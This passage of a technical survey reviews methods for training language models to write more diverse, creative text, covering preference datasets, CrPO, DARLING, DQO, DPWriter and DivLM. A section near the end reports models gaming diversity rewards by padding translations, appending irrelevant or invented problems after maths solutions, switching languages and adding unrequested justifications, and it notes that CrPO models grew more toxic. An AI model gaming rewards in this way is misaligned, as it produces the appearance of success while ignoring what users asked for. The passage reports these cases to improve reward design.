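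Raters asked to judge creativity may still mistake length or polish for it, and they may disagree about what is creative. Suppose 60% of readers find the octopus story more creative than one about a drowned town, and 40% think the opposite. A single reward model learns only that the octopus story is slightly better, and training exaggerates that lead, as in Slocum and colleagues' example of a majority preference. With β at 0.1, two ideas that started out equally likely end up with probabilities of 98% and 2%.

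Raters, like DivPO, can choose only among the responses the model generates. If the model writes the octopus story 2% of the time, four independent samples will include it only about 8% of the time.

### Creativity tests as training data

Psychologists have long given people creativity tests and asked judges to score the answers. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, collected scored answers from other researchers and a public archive. Their dataset, MuCE (Multitask Creativity Evaluation), contains 245,030 responses to 587 prompts, covering 25 tasks and 11 languages. For example, judges gave "porcelain" a low score as a nickname for a plate and "Shrunken UFO" a high one.

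More than a third of the responses come from a single test, which involves finding new uses for everyday objects. Other tasks involve coming up with metaphors, solutions to everyday problems or the consequences of an unlikely event. Stories, poems and essays make up only 2.5% of the data.

Between two and 75 people rated each response. The researchers used a search algorithm to find the group of raters in each source dataset whose scores were most reliable together, dropped the others, and combined the remaining scores on a scale from 10 to 50. This removes careless raters, but it may also remove people with unusual taste, because their scores also differ from those of the other raters.

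For training, Ismayilzada and colleagues used only English responses that scored at least 20 and on which all raters agreed. They paired responses to the same prompt whose scores differed by a margin of 5 points and labelled the higher-rated one as chosen. This produced 42,058 pairs for 142 prompts. About 40% of the pairs concern research questions, hypotheses or experiments, and 4% are stories or essays. The researchers acknowledge that requiring agreement may hide real differences of opinion.

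MuCE avoids the problem of near-identical candidates, because people wrote the responses and each prompt has about 400 responses on average. Deviation weighting should also work better on MuCE than on the Reddit stories, where at least half of the prompts had only two stories to compare.

### Four signals in one loss

Creative Preference Optimization (CrPO) extends deviation weighting from one signal to four. It keeps DDPO's loss but replaces the deviation weight δ_c with

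w = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

All four scores describe the chosen response c, and Ismayilzada and colleagues rescale each to run from 0 to 1. The λs set how much each score counts. With λ_d at 1 and the others at 0, CrPO is the same as DDPO. Before rescaling, the scores are:

- diversity = the deviation of c among the chosen responses to the prompt
- novelty = |DSI(c) − DSI(C)|, where C is the set of chosen responses to the prompt
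- surprise = 2^(−log P(c)), where P(c) is the probability that another model, Gemma 2 27B, gives the response
- quality = the score from a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B

DSI (divergent semantic integration) measures the spread of meaning within a single text, so the novelty score doesn't compare the idea in one response with the ideas in others. The score also uses an absolute difference, so a response whose words are unusually close in meaning can score as highly as one whose words are unusually far apart. The paper calls the result of its surprise formula perplexity, which normally averages over tokens, but the printed formula doesn't average and would strongly favour long responses.

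Suppose the octopus story scores 0.8 for diversity, 0.4 for novelty, 0.6 for surprise and 0.3 for quality, while a shipwreck story scores 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and each is preferred in its own pair. With the first three signals weighted equally, the octopus pair counts 4.5 times as much as the shipwreck pair (1.8 to 0.4). Adding quality at the same weight reduces this to about 1.6 times (2.1 to 1.3). Human ratings still determine which response in each pair is chosen, and the four signals affect only how much the model learns from that pair.

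### Which signals helped

Ismayilzada and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on 5,275 highly rated MuCE responses, then trained separate versions with plain DPO and with different combinations of the four signals. They tested the models on 15 new prompts, including nine from two tasks absent from training, poems and sentence completion.

Plain DPO on the MuCE pairs produced more novel, diverse and surprising responses than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding each signal gave the best result on the measure for that signal. A weight of 0.5 worked best for most signals, and higher weights either did not help or made results slightly worse. As with the Reddit stories, more of the change seems to come from the data than from the weighting.

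These tests favour CrPO because training and testing use the same formulas for novelty, diversity and surprise. The quality score comes from a reward model that the researchers trained on MuCE's own pairs, so it is close to a predicted creativity rating and favours models trained on those pairs.

Adding the quality signal raised the quality score but lowered the measures that the other three signals were meant to improve. The cause may be a reward model that is poor at judging stories, rather than a real trade-off between quality and originality. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had reward models pick the best of four stories, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The Skywork model that supplied CrPO's quality signal was right 32.7% of the time, and 29.8% where the stories differed mainly in creativity.

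On NoveltyBench, CrPO models gave more distinct answers than the other models compared, but the model with only supervised fine-tuning had a slightly higher quality-adjusted score.

In the human evaluation, 15 people compared endings to unfinished sentences and chose the more creative one, with instructions to ignore length and detail. The version with novelty, diversity and surprise beat plain DPO, supervised fine-tuning, the original Llama model and GPT-4o. The version with all four signals did slightly worse. The test was small, with 320 comparisons, or at most 16 for each CrPO model against each baseline. In 16 comparisons, two equally good models would split 11 to 5 or wider about one time in five. The participants also saw only the four responses per prompt with the highest automatic creativity scores, so the test doesn't measure how creative a typical response is.

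The paper prints one ending from each model for "At a sleepover we ...". The endings from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all describe building a fort out of pillows or blankets. In the ending from the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise, the guests build a rollercoaster out of air mattresses. In the ending from the version trained for surprise alone, they operate on each other to implant an adrenaline gland. Three of the ten versions with preference training describe an experiment, and a fourth describes a laboratory. These are single examples, but the many science tasks in the training pairs may have led the models to repeat scientific themes.

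MuCE also includes tests of malevolent creativity, such as thinking of ways to take revenge. Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that CrPO models were more likely to write toxic or unsafe responses, even to harmless prompts.

### A later test on stories

Sahu and colleagues tested CreativeInstruct, their method for training a model to mark its own creative passages, alongside a CrPO version of Llama 3.1 8B. They also fine-tuned a model on CreativeInstruct's training text without the markers. A base model and an instruct model had written that text together, taking turns within each response, and nobody had rated it for creativity. The table gives the results on story prompts, with coherence and relevance scored out of 5.

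| | Vendi score | Plot distance (LLM-GED) | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 2.91 | 0.366 | 3.69 | 3.99 |
| CrPO | 3.85 | 0.514 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| Mixed text, no markers | 3.98 | 0.523 | 3.43 | 3.42 |
| CreativeInstruct | 4.75 | 0.545 | 3.55 | 3.39 |

CrPO's gain in diversity carries over to stories, even though stories made up less than 4% of its training pairs. But its stories were the least relevant to the prompt, scoring 0.9 points below the instruct model's. Training on short answers may be one reason, since a one-sentence ending has little room to go off topic. The rerun includes only one CrPO model, so it can't show whether a particular signal caused the drop in relevance.

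Imitating the mixed text gave at least as much diversity as CrPO, with a smaller loss of relevance. So for stories, creativity ratings have no clear advantage over a method that only brings back some of the base model's writing.

### Whose taste the data record

Other collections contain more fiction but rarely include direct judgments of creativity. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used upvotes on Reddit stories, while *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) had readers choose between 150-word passages. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) hired professional screenwriters. Xia and colleagues combined readership figures with pairs that language models had written or labelled. The table compares the four.

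| | Training data | Source of the judgements | Test on a model that writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 43,827 pairs | Reddit upvotes | Picking the best and worst of 64 stories |
| Chung and colleagues | 6,000 choices | 60 readers | None |
| Li and colleagues | Over 4,000 pairs, plus machine-labelled pairs | Screenwriters and language models | Reinforcement learning on stories |
| Xia and colleagues | About 100,000 pairs | Readership figures and language models | Picking the best of 16 stories |

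Upvotes measure popularity, which depends partly on a story's length and when it was posted. Before Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths, the story with more upvotes was longer in 65% of pairs. They also required the more popular story to be the later one, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. A small reward model trained without the timing rule reached only 65% accuracy. Another, trained without balanced lengths, reached 70% and usually chose the longer story. Both were trained on at least nine times as much data as the filtered set contains. Upvotes still carry some information about originality. In 50 pairs that the researchers read, the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour.

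Expert and general readers can give opposite labels. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers. It reports that when the models worked from prompts alone, the odds that a trained reader would judge the human passage better written were about eight to one, while general readers favoured the AI passages. The trained readers agreed moderately with one another about writing quality (a kappa of 0.41), and the general readers hardly at all (0.08). *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models which features of a text predict each reader's choices and finds a similar division, with most experts in one cluster and most general readers in the other.

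A reward model trained on everyone's choices loses the differences between readers' tastes. In *LiteraryTaste*, a small model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices 75.8% of the time, while the same kind of model predicted the majority's choice only 67.7% of the time. About 15 choices from one reader were enough for roughly 70% accuracy, but readers' survey answers about their tastes added little.

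Only Li and colleagues used their judgements to train a story writer. Their reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing between two stories, agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs. They used it to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue stories from an outline. Human judges preferred the trained model's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59% of the time and Gemini's 25% of the time. Against a model trained with an ordinary reward model, it won 67% of comparisons and lost 21%. The researchers did not measure diversity, and the outline fixed the main events. Many of their labels also came from language models, and they kept those labels only when all the models agreed, which again excludes the stories most likely to divide readers.

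Preference data can also come from expert edits, with the edited version as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. WQRM, the writing-quality model that Sahu and colleagues used as a judge, was trained on such edits. On Xia and colleagues' test, it picked the best of four stories 24.0% of the time, no better than guessing. An edit usually improves the wording but keeps the idea, so edits may give a model little information about which ideas are better.

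### Can reward models recognise a good unusual story?

General reward models do poorly at judging creative writing when obvious clues to the preferred text are removed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, after removing responses with clear errors and pairs with large differences in length. Reward models that output only a score were right 52.7% of the time on average, and language models acting as judges were right 53.9% of the time. One reward model that reasons before judging reached 81.8% in English, but a similar model of the same size reached only 56.8%, so reasoning alone can't explain the result. Length may still have given some clues, because the lengths of the chosen English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

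Fein and colleagues found that reasoning reduced their reward models' agreement with upvotes from 78% to 72%. In Li and colleagues' study, the reasoning model did far better than an ordinary one, which reached 54.1%. The amount of data may explain some of the difference between the studies. Fein and colleagues had about ten times as many human-labelled pairs, perhaps enough for a model to learn readers' taste directly, while a model with fewer examples may rely more on written reasoning.

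Which reasons a judge gives may also matter. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that a judge model choosing between two responses can pick the right one by luck and give a worthless explanation. They therefore used 12,000 human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should cover, and rewarded the judge for covering them correctly. This improved the judge's accuracy on all seven of their test sets, including LitBench. But the critiques came from a general dataset, so they don't specifically teach the judge to value originality.

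Xia and colleagues' own model, StoryReward, comes closest to recognising unusual work. Its better version picked the best of four stories 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, the strongest existing model in the test. Where creativity was the main difference, the figures were 78.8% and 63.7%, but those cases were identified using scores from language models.

In 509 of the 1,133 test cases, the best story was also the only one by a human writer, so a reward model could do well by recognising human prose. Most existing models did worse on these cases, which suggests they score machine-written stories higher. StoryReward did better, but the stories it picked had more extreme variation in sentence length than the reference stories. Xia and colleagues suspect that StoryReward treats this feature of human writing as a sign of quality.

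One of their ablations supports using real readers' choices. They replaced about 6,000 pairs of human stories, labelled by readership, with pairs in which the preferred story came from the larger of two models. The reward model's accuracy on creativity fell from 78.8% to 70.4%, while its accuracy on coherence rose from 77.5% to 82.3%. Training a reward model to recognise creative stories may therefore make it slightly worse at recognising coherent ones.

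None of these benchmarks groups stories by how unusual they are. A reward model could be right 75% of the time overall and still reject most good stories with a rare premise.

### Showing raters different candidates

Developers normally sample each candidate response independently, so most of the candidates that raters see repeat the model's default answer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead had one model write several responses at once that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

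They measured the effect on everyday chatbot requests, using a scale that runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. A set of four responses included a traditional one 15% of the time with independent sampling and 60% of the time with the new prompt.

They also tested whether training could teach a model to favour particular values. Models fine-tuned on independent samples beat the original only about half the time, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on candidates from the new prompt won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. This shows that varied candidates make a preference easier to learn. But GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the test does not show that human raters would see the same improvement.

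The researchers then used this design to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagree, not just the average. Most of the requests are ordinary, and the researchers prompted the model for responses that differ in values rather than plot. *Rushes*, by Xu, Leandro and colleagues, is closer to fiction. It records 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of branching-story games, along with the options they rejected. Those choices show what kept players engaged, which may not be the most creative option.

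The same design could work for fiction if a model wrote four stories with different plots and raters chose the most creative. Keeping each rater's choices separate would also preserve minority tastes, so readers who prefer a story about a drowned town could have their own reward model. Stories would then vary from reader to reader, but someone who asked for ten stories about the sea might still get ten about drowned towns.

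## How does a reward for difference work in reinforcement learning?

Better ratings can improve each story, but each rating covers only one or two stories, so ratings don't discourage the model from writing a tenth story about a drowned town. GRPO already samples a group of responses to each prompt, so developers can make each response's reward depend on the others in its group.

For a group of n responses with rewards r₁ to rₙ, GRPO gives response i the advantage

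A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. The size of the advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response. The full objective also limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and usually includes a KL penalty.

With an ordinary reward, a shipwreck story earns the same score whether one in ten of the model's stories is about a shipwreck or all of them are. Suppose instead that the reward is the quality q of a response times the share of the other responses that have a different idea. If the model writes an idea with probability p, then on average a share 1 − p of the other responses have a different idea, so the expected reward is q(1 − p). Training makes the best-rewarded idea more common, which lowers its reward, until all the ideas the model still writes earn the same expected reward.

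In the earlier comparison of objectives, standard training with β at 0.1 gave 85% shipwreck stories, 14% octopus stories and 0.3% incoherent treasure hunts. With very large groups and no KL penalty, the group reward would produce equal shares of shipwreck and octopus stories, whatever the starting proportions, as long as some octopus stories appear in the samples. But if the treasure hunt scored 0.6 instead of 0.5, it would make up about 9% of the output, because the reward for rarity would offset its low score.

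### Multiplying quality by difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* uses this product in DARLING. A classifier sorts the responses in a group by meaning, and the reward for response i is

r_i = q_i × d_i

where d_i is the share of the other responses with a different meaning. The classifier learned from the same hand-labelled pairs as NoveltyBench's own, but it can read texts of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 512. It agreed with people on 78% of 100 held-out pairs.

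Suppose responses A, B, C and D have quality 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the first three share one meaning. A, B and C each differ only from D, one of the three other responses, so each has a diversity score of 1/3, while D differs from all three and scores 1. The table gives each response's reward under three rules, with its distance from the group average in brackets.

| | Quality alone | Quality × diversity | Quality + a tenth of diversity |
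|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (+0.13) | 0.30 (−0.06) | 0.93 (+0.11) |
| B and C | 0.80 (+0.03) | 0.27 (−0.09) | 0.83 (+0.01) |
| D | 0.60 (−0.18) | 0.60 (+0.24) | 0.70 (−0.13) |

Multiplying quality by diversity makes D the only response that training reinforces. Adding a tenth of the diversity score to quality instead leaves A ahead, and D overtakes it only if the weight exceeds 0.45. But with multiplication, D would still beat A if its quality were only 0.35, since its product would be 0.35 and A's is 0.30. A quality threshold prevents this by giving credit for difference only to responses that are good enough. In mathematics, developers can limit the credit to correct solutions, but for stories they have to choose a cut-off on a reward model's scale.

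The product also depends on where that scale's zero is. Subtracting 0.7 from every quality score wouldn't change what ordinary GRPO learns, because it uses only differences from the average. But the product would become 0.07 for A and −0.10 for D, so A would win. Multiplying saves developers from choosing a weight, but they still have to make sure the scale has a sensible zero.

Multiplying the two scores and adding them gave similar results. Adding them, after scaling both to the same mean and spread within each group, led to 5.23 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.49 for multiplying. Quality was also similar. In the worked example, adding the scores would reinforce both A and D.

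### What DARLING gained

The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 real requests to ChatGPT, with eight responses to each. They compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO, DivPO, and GRPO-Unlikeliness, which gives a higher reward to responses the model is less likely to write. AlpacaEval measures wins on general requests, and EQ-Bench rates creative writing from pairwise comparisons.

| | 8B: distinct answers | 8B: AlpacaEval | 8B: EQ-Bench | 70B: distinct answers | 70B: EQ-Bench |
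|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 | 2.95 | 737 |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 | 2.31 | 1261 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 639 | | |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.53 | 45.6% | 724 | 3.15 | 1346 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 | 4.26 | 1531 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, while DARLING kept it at about the starting level. On the larger model, which started with less diversity, DARLING added some diversity. On EQ-Bench, the smaller model trained with DARLING scored especially well on originality and avoiding clichés.

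The paper also reports that rewarding diversity improves quality, because the model explores more during training. Part of that improvement comes from leaving out the division by the standard deviation in the GRPO formula. DARLING drops this division because it makes small differences count as much as large ones. With the division, four responses with scores of 0.79, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.76 get exactly the same advantages as A, B, C and D, even if a noisy reward model produced the differences by chance.

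Removing the division raises ordinary GRPO's win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half of the way to DARLING's 55.2%. On the creative prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate rises from 61.1% to 68.1%, almost equal to DARLING's 68.8%. The gain in diversity comes from the new reward, since ordinary GRPO without the division still gives only 2.28 distinct answers. But DARLING gives only 3.35 if the division is left in, so it needs both changes.

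The researchers also replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in only one response. Judges rated the resulting model's answers about as highly as DARLING's, but the number of distinct answers fell to 3.59. For competition mathematics, DARLING used a separate classifier that compared solution strategies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 26.9% of problems in one attempt when trained with DARLING, 23.4% with ordinary GRPO, and 22.5% with the word-sequence count.

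### Measuring difference as a volume

Like deviation, the share of differing responses can be high for a group with only two ideas, such as three identical shipwreck stories and three identical octopus stories. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* introduces DQO (diversity quality optimization), which avoids this problem by measuring the diversity of the group as a whole.

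DQO uses an encoder to turn each response into a vector of length 1, and builds a table L of the dot products between all pairs. For two responses at an angle θ, its determinant is

det L = 1 × 1 − cos θ × cos θ = sin² θ

For two responses, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that has their vectors as its sides. The value is 1 when the vectors are at a right angle, 0.25 when they are 30 degrees apart, and 0 when the responses are identical, because the parallelogram collapses into a line. With more responses, the determinant is a squared volume, and a single exact copy reduces it to 0, so the two-idea group above scores 0.

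For each group of k responses, the objective is

sum of rewards + α log det L − β × KL(p‖p_ref)

Geometrically, each response is a vector, and higher quality makes it longer. If α equals β, the best possible model samples groups of responses in proportion to the squared volume their vectors span, where each vector has squared length p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/α). A response can add volume by being better or by pointing in a new direction. The vector's length also increases with the response's probability under the reference model, so responses that model rarely produces still start at a disadvantage.

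This objective is unstable in training, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as two responses become identical. DQO therefore adds the identity matrix I to L, and credits each response only with what it contributes:

bonus_i = log( det(L + I) / det(L without i + I) )

For two responses whose vectors are at an angle θ, the bonus is log((4 − cos² θ)/2), which is 0.69 at a right angle and 0.41 for an exact copy. If A, B and C in the worked example have identical vectors and D is at a right angle to them, the bonus is 0.29 for each of A, B and C and 0.69 for D. With α at 1, D's total is 1.29, higher than A's 1.19. If D's quality were 0.35, its total would be only 1.04, lower than A's. Because the bonus is added to quality and has an upper limit, it can't make up for an arbitrarily large quality gap.

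Lowering the weight of the identity matrix loosens the limit on how much the bonus can vary. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, cutting this weight from 1 to 0.1 raised the share of different four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96 but lowered the quality score from 6.56 to 3.44.

One test compares the determinant with average distance as a diversity reward, using a single prompt that asks for a city to visit. In 100 answers after ordinary GRPO, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With average distance, 85 answers were New Orleans or Asheville. With the determinant, the model named 11 cities, led by Budapest with 45 answers, Chiang Mai with 22 and New Orleans with 19. The chance that two requests return the same city is about 94% for GRPO, 38% for average distance and 29% for the determinant. So most of the improvement comes from having any diversity reward,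 and the determinant adds a smaller amount.

The main experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares DQO with reward-only training and with two methods that favour unlikely responses or high entropy. Distinct-4 is the share of four-word sequences in ten responses that are different, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Dolly: Distinct-4 | Dolly: quality of one answer | Dolly: best of ten | GSM8K: Distinct-4 | GSM8K: solved within ten attempts |
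|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| Favouring unlikely responses | 0.70 | 5.86 | 8.50 | 0.86 | 80.4% |
| Favouring entropy | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 91.2% |

DQO is the only method that does well on both tasks, though on most individual measures another method matches or beats it. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 on Dolly increased Distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.82 but lowered the quality of a single answer from 5.84 to 5.42. Sampling larger groups also increased diversity. The choice of encoder made little difference.

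The researchers also trained on summaries of news articles and on stories of three or four sentences. In a small study across all four tasks, people rated which model's answers were more varied, and their average was about 0.66 in favour of DQO on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, gave DQO's stories 0.8 for diversity and the baseline's 0.4, but its comments also said that DQO's stories kept returning to retired people looking back on their lives, with new names and professions. The baseline's stories mostly began with an older woman pausing.

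### Branching while the model plans

DARLING and DQO change only how training scores a group. If all the stories in the group follow the same plan, there is little difference to reward. *DPWriter* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the model produce different plans before it writes.

They first fine-tune it on 43,000 examples in which a five-part plan comes before the reasoning and the text. The parts cover the goal and audience, the information and point of view, the structure, the style, and the reader's experience. GPT-4.1 wrote the plans from existing responses. Reinforcement learning then works as follows:

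1. The model writes many versions of the first part of the plan.
2. A program keeps the eight that differ most in wording.
3. The model continues each of the eight in K different ways, and the program keeps one continuation of each, again favouring difference.
4. After the last part, the model completes the eight plans as eight responses.

The reward for each response is its quality q if q is below a threshold, and otherwise

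(1 − λ) × q + λ × q × d

where d measures how many of its word sequences appear in no other response, relative to its length. With λ at 0.5 and the shares from the worked example as d, A and D would both get 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, a D of quality 0.35 would get just 0.35. The formula has an odd side effect, though. A response just above the threshold that shares all its wording with others gets only half of its quality score, so it can earn less than a response just below the threshold.

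On WritingBench, DPWriter based on Qwen3 4B scored 6.43 for quality and 10.45 for embedding distance (on a scale of 100), compared with 6.32 and 9.07 for GRPO. On NoveltyBench, it gave 8.66 distinct answers, compared with 7.77 for GRPO. When asked five times to name a Harry Potter book, it named five different books, whereas the GRPO model named the first book four times. The gains were smaller with Llama 3.2 3B, where embedding distance was 12.03, compared with 12.01 for GRPO.

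DPWriter mostly preserves diversity that fine-tuning had already provided. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned Qwen model had an embedding distance of 10.99 and a quality score of 6.04. After reinforcement learning with DPWriter, the distance was slightly lower, at 10.45, and the quality score was higher.

Most of this protection comes from the diversity reward. Embedding distance was 10.05 with the diversity reward but no branching, compared with 9.19, barely above GRPO's, when branching was used without that reward. Branching helps more when K is larger. At K = 128, a length-corrected count of distinct words and phrases reached 9.59, compared with 8.81 in the main setting and 8.63 without branching. But with eight plans in progress, K = 128 requires sampling 1,024 continuations for each later part of the plan.

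Cao and colleagues also retrained DARLING in their own setup but did not reproduce its earlier lead. With Qwen, DARLING gave 7.07 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, fewer than GRPO. With Llama, it gave 5.79 to GRPO's 5.69. One possible reason is that GRPO caused much less collapse in this setup, so there was less for DARLING to prevent. Another is that they may have divided by the standard deviation when training DARLING, as they do in their formula for GRPO. DARLING depends on leaving that division out.

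### Training on fiction before the reward

The narrowness of the starting model can also limit what a group reward can achieve. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos therefore start their method, DivLM, with the further training on creative writing mentioned earlier, using 18 million tokens of novels and stories. They then restore some of the model's instruction-following with the formula

new weights = retrained base weights + s × (instruct weights − base weights)

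When s is 0, the model is a pure text predictor, and when s is 1, it regains the full effect of instruction training. The paper sets s to 0.6, then uses GRPO to train the model on 3,000 story prompts, with ten stories for each.

The quality score is the average of three yes-or-no checks: whether the story follows the prompt, has an ending and contains no comments to the user. A badly flawed story gets −1 instead. If a story passes at least two checks, it also earns a diversity score from 0 to 1, the average of its scores for the four features in their diversity measure (genre, tone, style and names). In ten stories with nine possible genres, for example, one genre should appear twice and the others once. If all ten stories share a genre, each gets 0 for it. Since the diversity score is only added, reaching the threshold can't reduce a story's reward as it can in DPWriter.

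The table shows what each stage contributed for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the average distance between embeddings, which was 0.297 for human stories.

| | Complete stories | Diversity score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 73% | 0.378 | 0.125 |
| Pre-training on fiction only | 11% | 0.570 | 0.174 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 99% | 0.447 | 0.167 |
| Both (DivLM) | 99% | 0.705 | 0.226 |
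| Both, rewarding embedding distance | 85% | 0.486 | 0.230 |
| DQO | 98% | 0.380 | 0.135 |
| DDPO | 2% | 0.638 | 0.236 |

Pre-training on fiction raised the diversity score more than reinforcement learning did on its own, but the model then finished only one story in nine. Reinforcement learning fixed this and made the stories more varied. Rewarding embedding distance instead of differences in genre, tone, style and names gave nearly the same embedding distance. However, the stories varied less in tone and style than those the fiction-trained model wrote before reinforcement learning.

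DivLM's average group of ten stories covers about 3.4 of the nine genres, up from 1.9, which is a clear improvement but far from an even spread. The diversity score is biased towards DivLM because it is also the training reward, but a human evaluation gives more independent support. Three people rated groups of five stories for 30 prompts. They gave DivLM 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.95 for DDPO and 2.82 for DQO. DivLM and DQO scored about 4.0 for quality, and DDPO scored 1.8.

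The threshold only works if the starting model can reach it. With s at 0.4 or below, the model wrote too many flawed stories to stay above the threshold, so it rarely earned the diversity reward. With s at 1, quality was high from the start, but its stories had too little variety left for the reward to increase diversity much.

### Richer vocabulary in literary translation

A translator needs to produce one good version, not ten different ones. Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Literary Machine Translation with Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, reward difference within a group for another purpose, which is to make each translation's vocabulary richer. They trained Qwen3 14B on books in Turkish, German and English with the reward

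0.3 × BLEU + 0.4 × COMET + 0.2 × diversity + 0.1 × length penalty

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and COMET is a learned score for how well the meaning survives. One version of the diversity reward is leave-one-out. It compares the share of different two-word sequences in the whole group, D(G), with the share when translation i is missing:

diversity_i = 0.5 + 5 × (D(G) − D(G without i)), limited to values from 0 to 1

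A translation scores above 0.5 if it adds new phrasing and below 0.5 if it repeats the others. The alternative, Self-BLEU, is 1 minus a translation's average overlap with each of the others.

The tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the results describe the vocabulary of single translations. The main measure, MTLD, is the average length of text before repeated words push the share of different words below a set level. From Turkish to English, MTLD was 96 after supervised fine-tuning and 133 after GRPO without a diversity reward. Adding the leave-one-out reward raised it to 155, but BLEU fell from 21.2 to 19.4. With the self-BLEU reward instead, MTLD was 145 and BLEU was almost unchanged at 21.1. From English to German, neither reward helped.

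The most dramatic result, for English-to-Turkish translation, is probably an artefact of the measure, MTLD. It rose from 202 to 1,102 with leave-one-out and to 1,086 with Self-BLEU. At Self-BLEU weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, MTLD was 133, 1,086, 182 and 958, and a steady effect of the reward would not explain these swings. The ratio of different words to all words rose only from 0.43 to 0.46 with Self-BLEU. Each result comes from a single training run, and no human readers judged the translations.

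### How models game these rewards

Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör noticed in early runs that the translations were growing longer, since more words give more chances for new sequences. Their length penalty is the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio of the translation's length to the reference's, so translations twice as long and half as long as the reference get the same penalty. But this penalty can't prevent every kind of gaming. With a weight of 0.6 on diversity, the model used varied Turkish words that matched the human translation poorly, and BLEU fell from 9.0 to 3.3.

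In DQO's mathematics experiments, the model added irrelevant text after its solutions when the quality reward checked only the final answer. In one response, it solved a problem about gold and silver coins, then went on to an unrelated question about powers of five. The extra text made the response more different without reducing its reward for correctness. Multiplying the diversity bonus by the response's similarity to the prompt did not stop this. The model correctly added up Bobby's lunch breaks, then continued with an invented problem about walking Bobby's dog. Scoring the whole response with a reward model solved this, because the irrelevant text then lowered the quality score.

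In DARLING's experiments, rewarding unusual word sequences in mathematics led the model to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was. The paper cites this as a reason to use a classifier of meaning instead, but a classifier can also leave loopholes. One test prompt asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it names three different shops in four answers, each with a long justification. The paper counts the two recommendations of the same shop as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ, although the user had asked for no reasons.

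Solati Dehkordi and Lampos expected their reward for names to cause similar trouble, because a model could fill a story with minor characters to dilute the names it shares with other stories. They therefore cap the number of names that count toward the reward at the original model's average. Stories without names get the average name score of the other stories, so the model gains nothing by leaving names out.

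All these safeguards apply within a single group. A model could still earn the reward by writing the same ten varied stories every time. Only a comparison with its earlier output, such as Albalak and colleagues' novelty reward, would discourage this.

### Diversity as a response to uncertainty

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) object to diversity bonuses more generally in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, because a bonus can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose one model writes good shipwreck stories 95% of the time and good octopus stories 5%, while another writes good shipwreck stories half the time and gibberish the other half. If good stories have quality 1 and gibberish has quality 0, the product of quality and diversity averages 0.095 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. DARLING reduces this problem by crediting each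 response only with its own product, so the gibberish itself earns nothing.

Their alternative, ROSA (randomized objectives, set actions), needs no measure of difference. It starts from the idea that developers don't know exactly what a reader wants, so it replaces the single reward with a range of possible reward functions R, each with a probability. The model writes n responses, and the objective is

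average over R of max( R(y₁), …, R(yₙ) )

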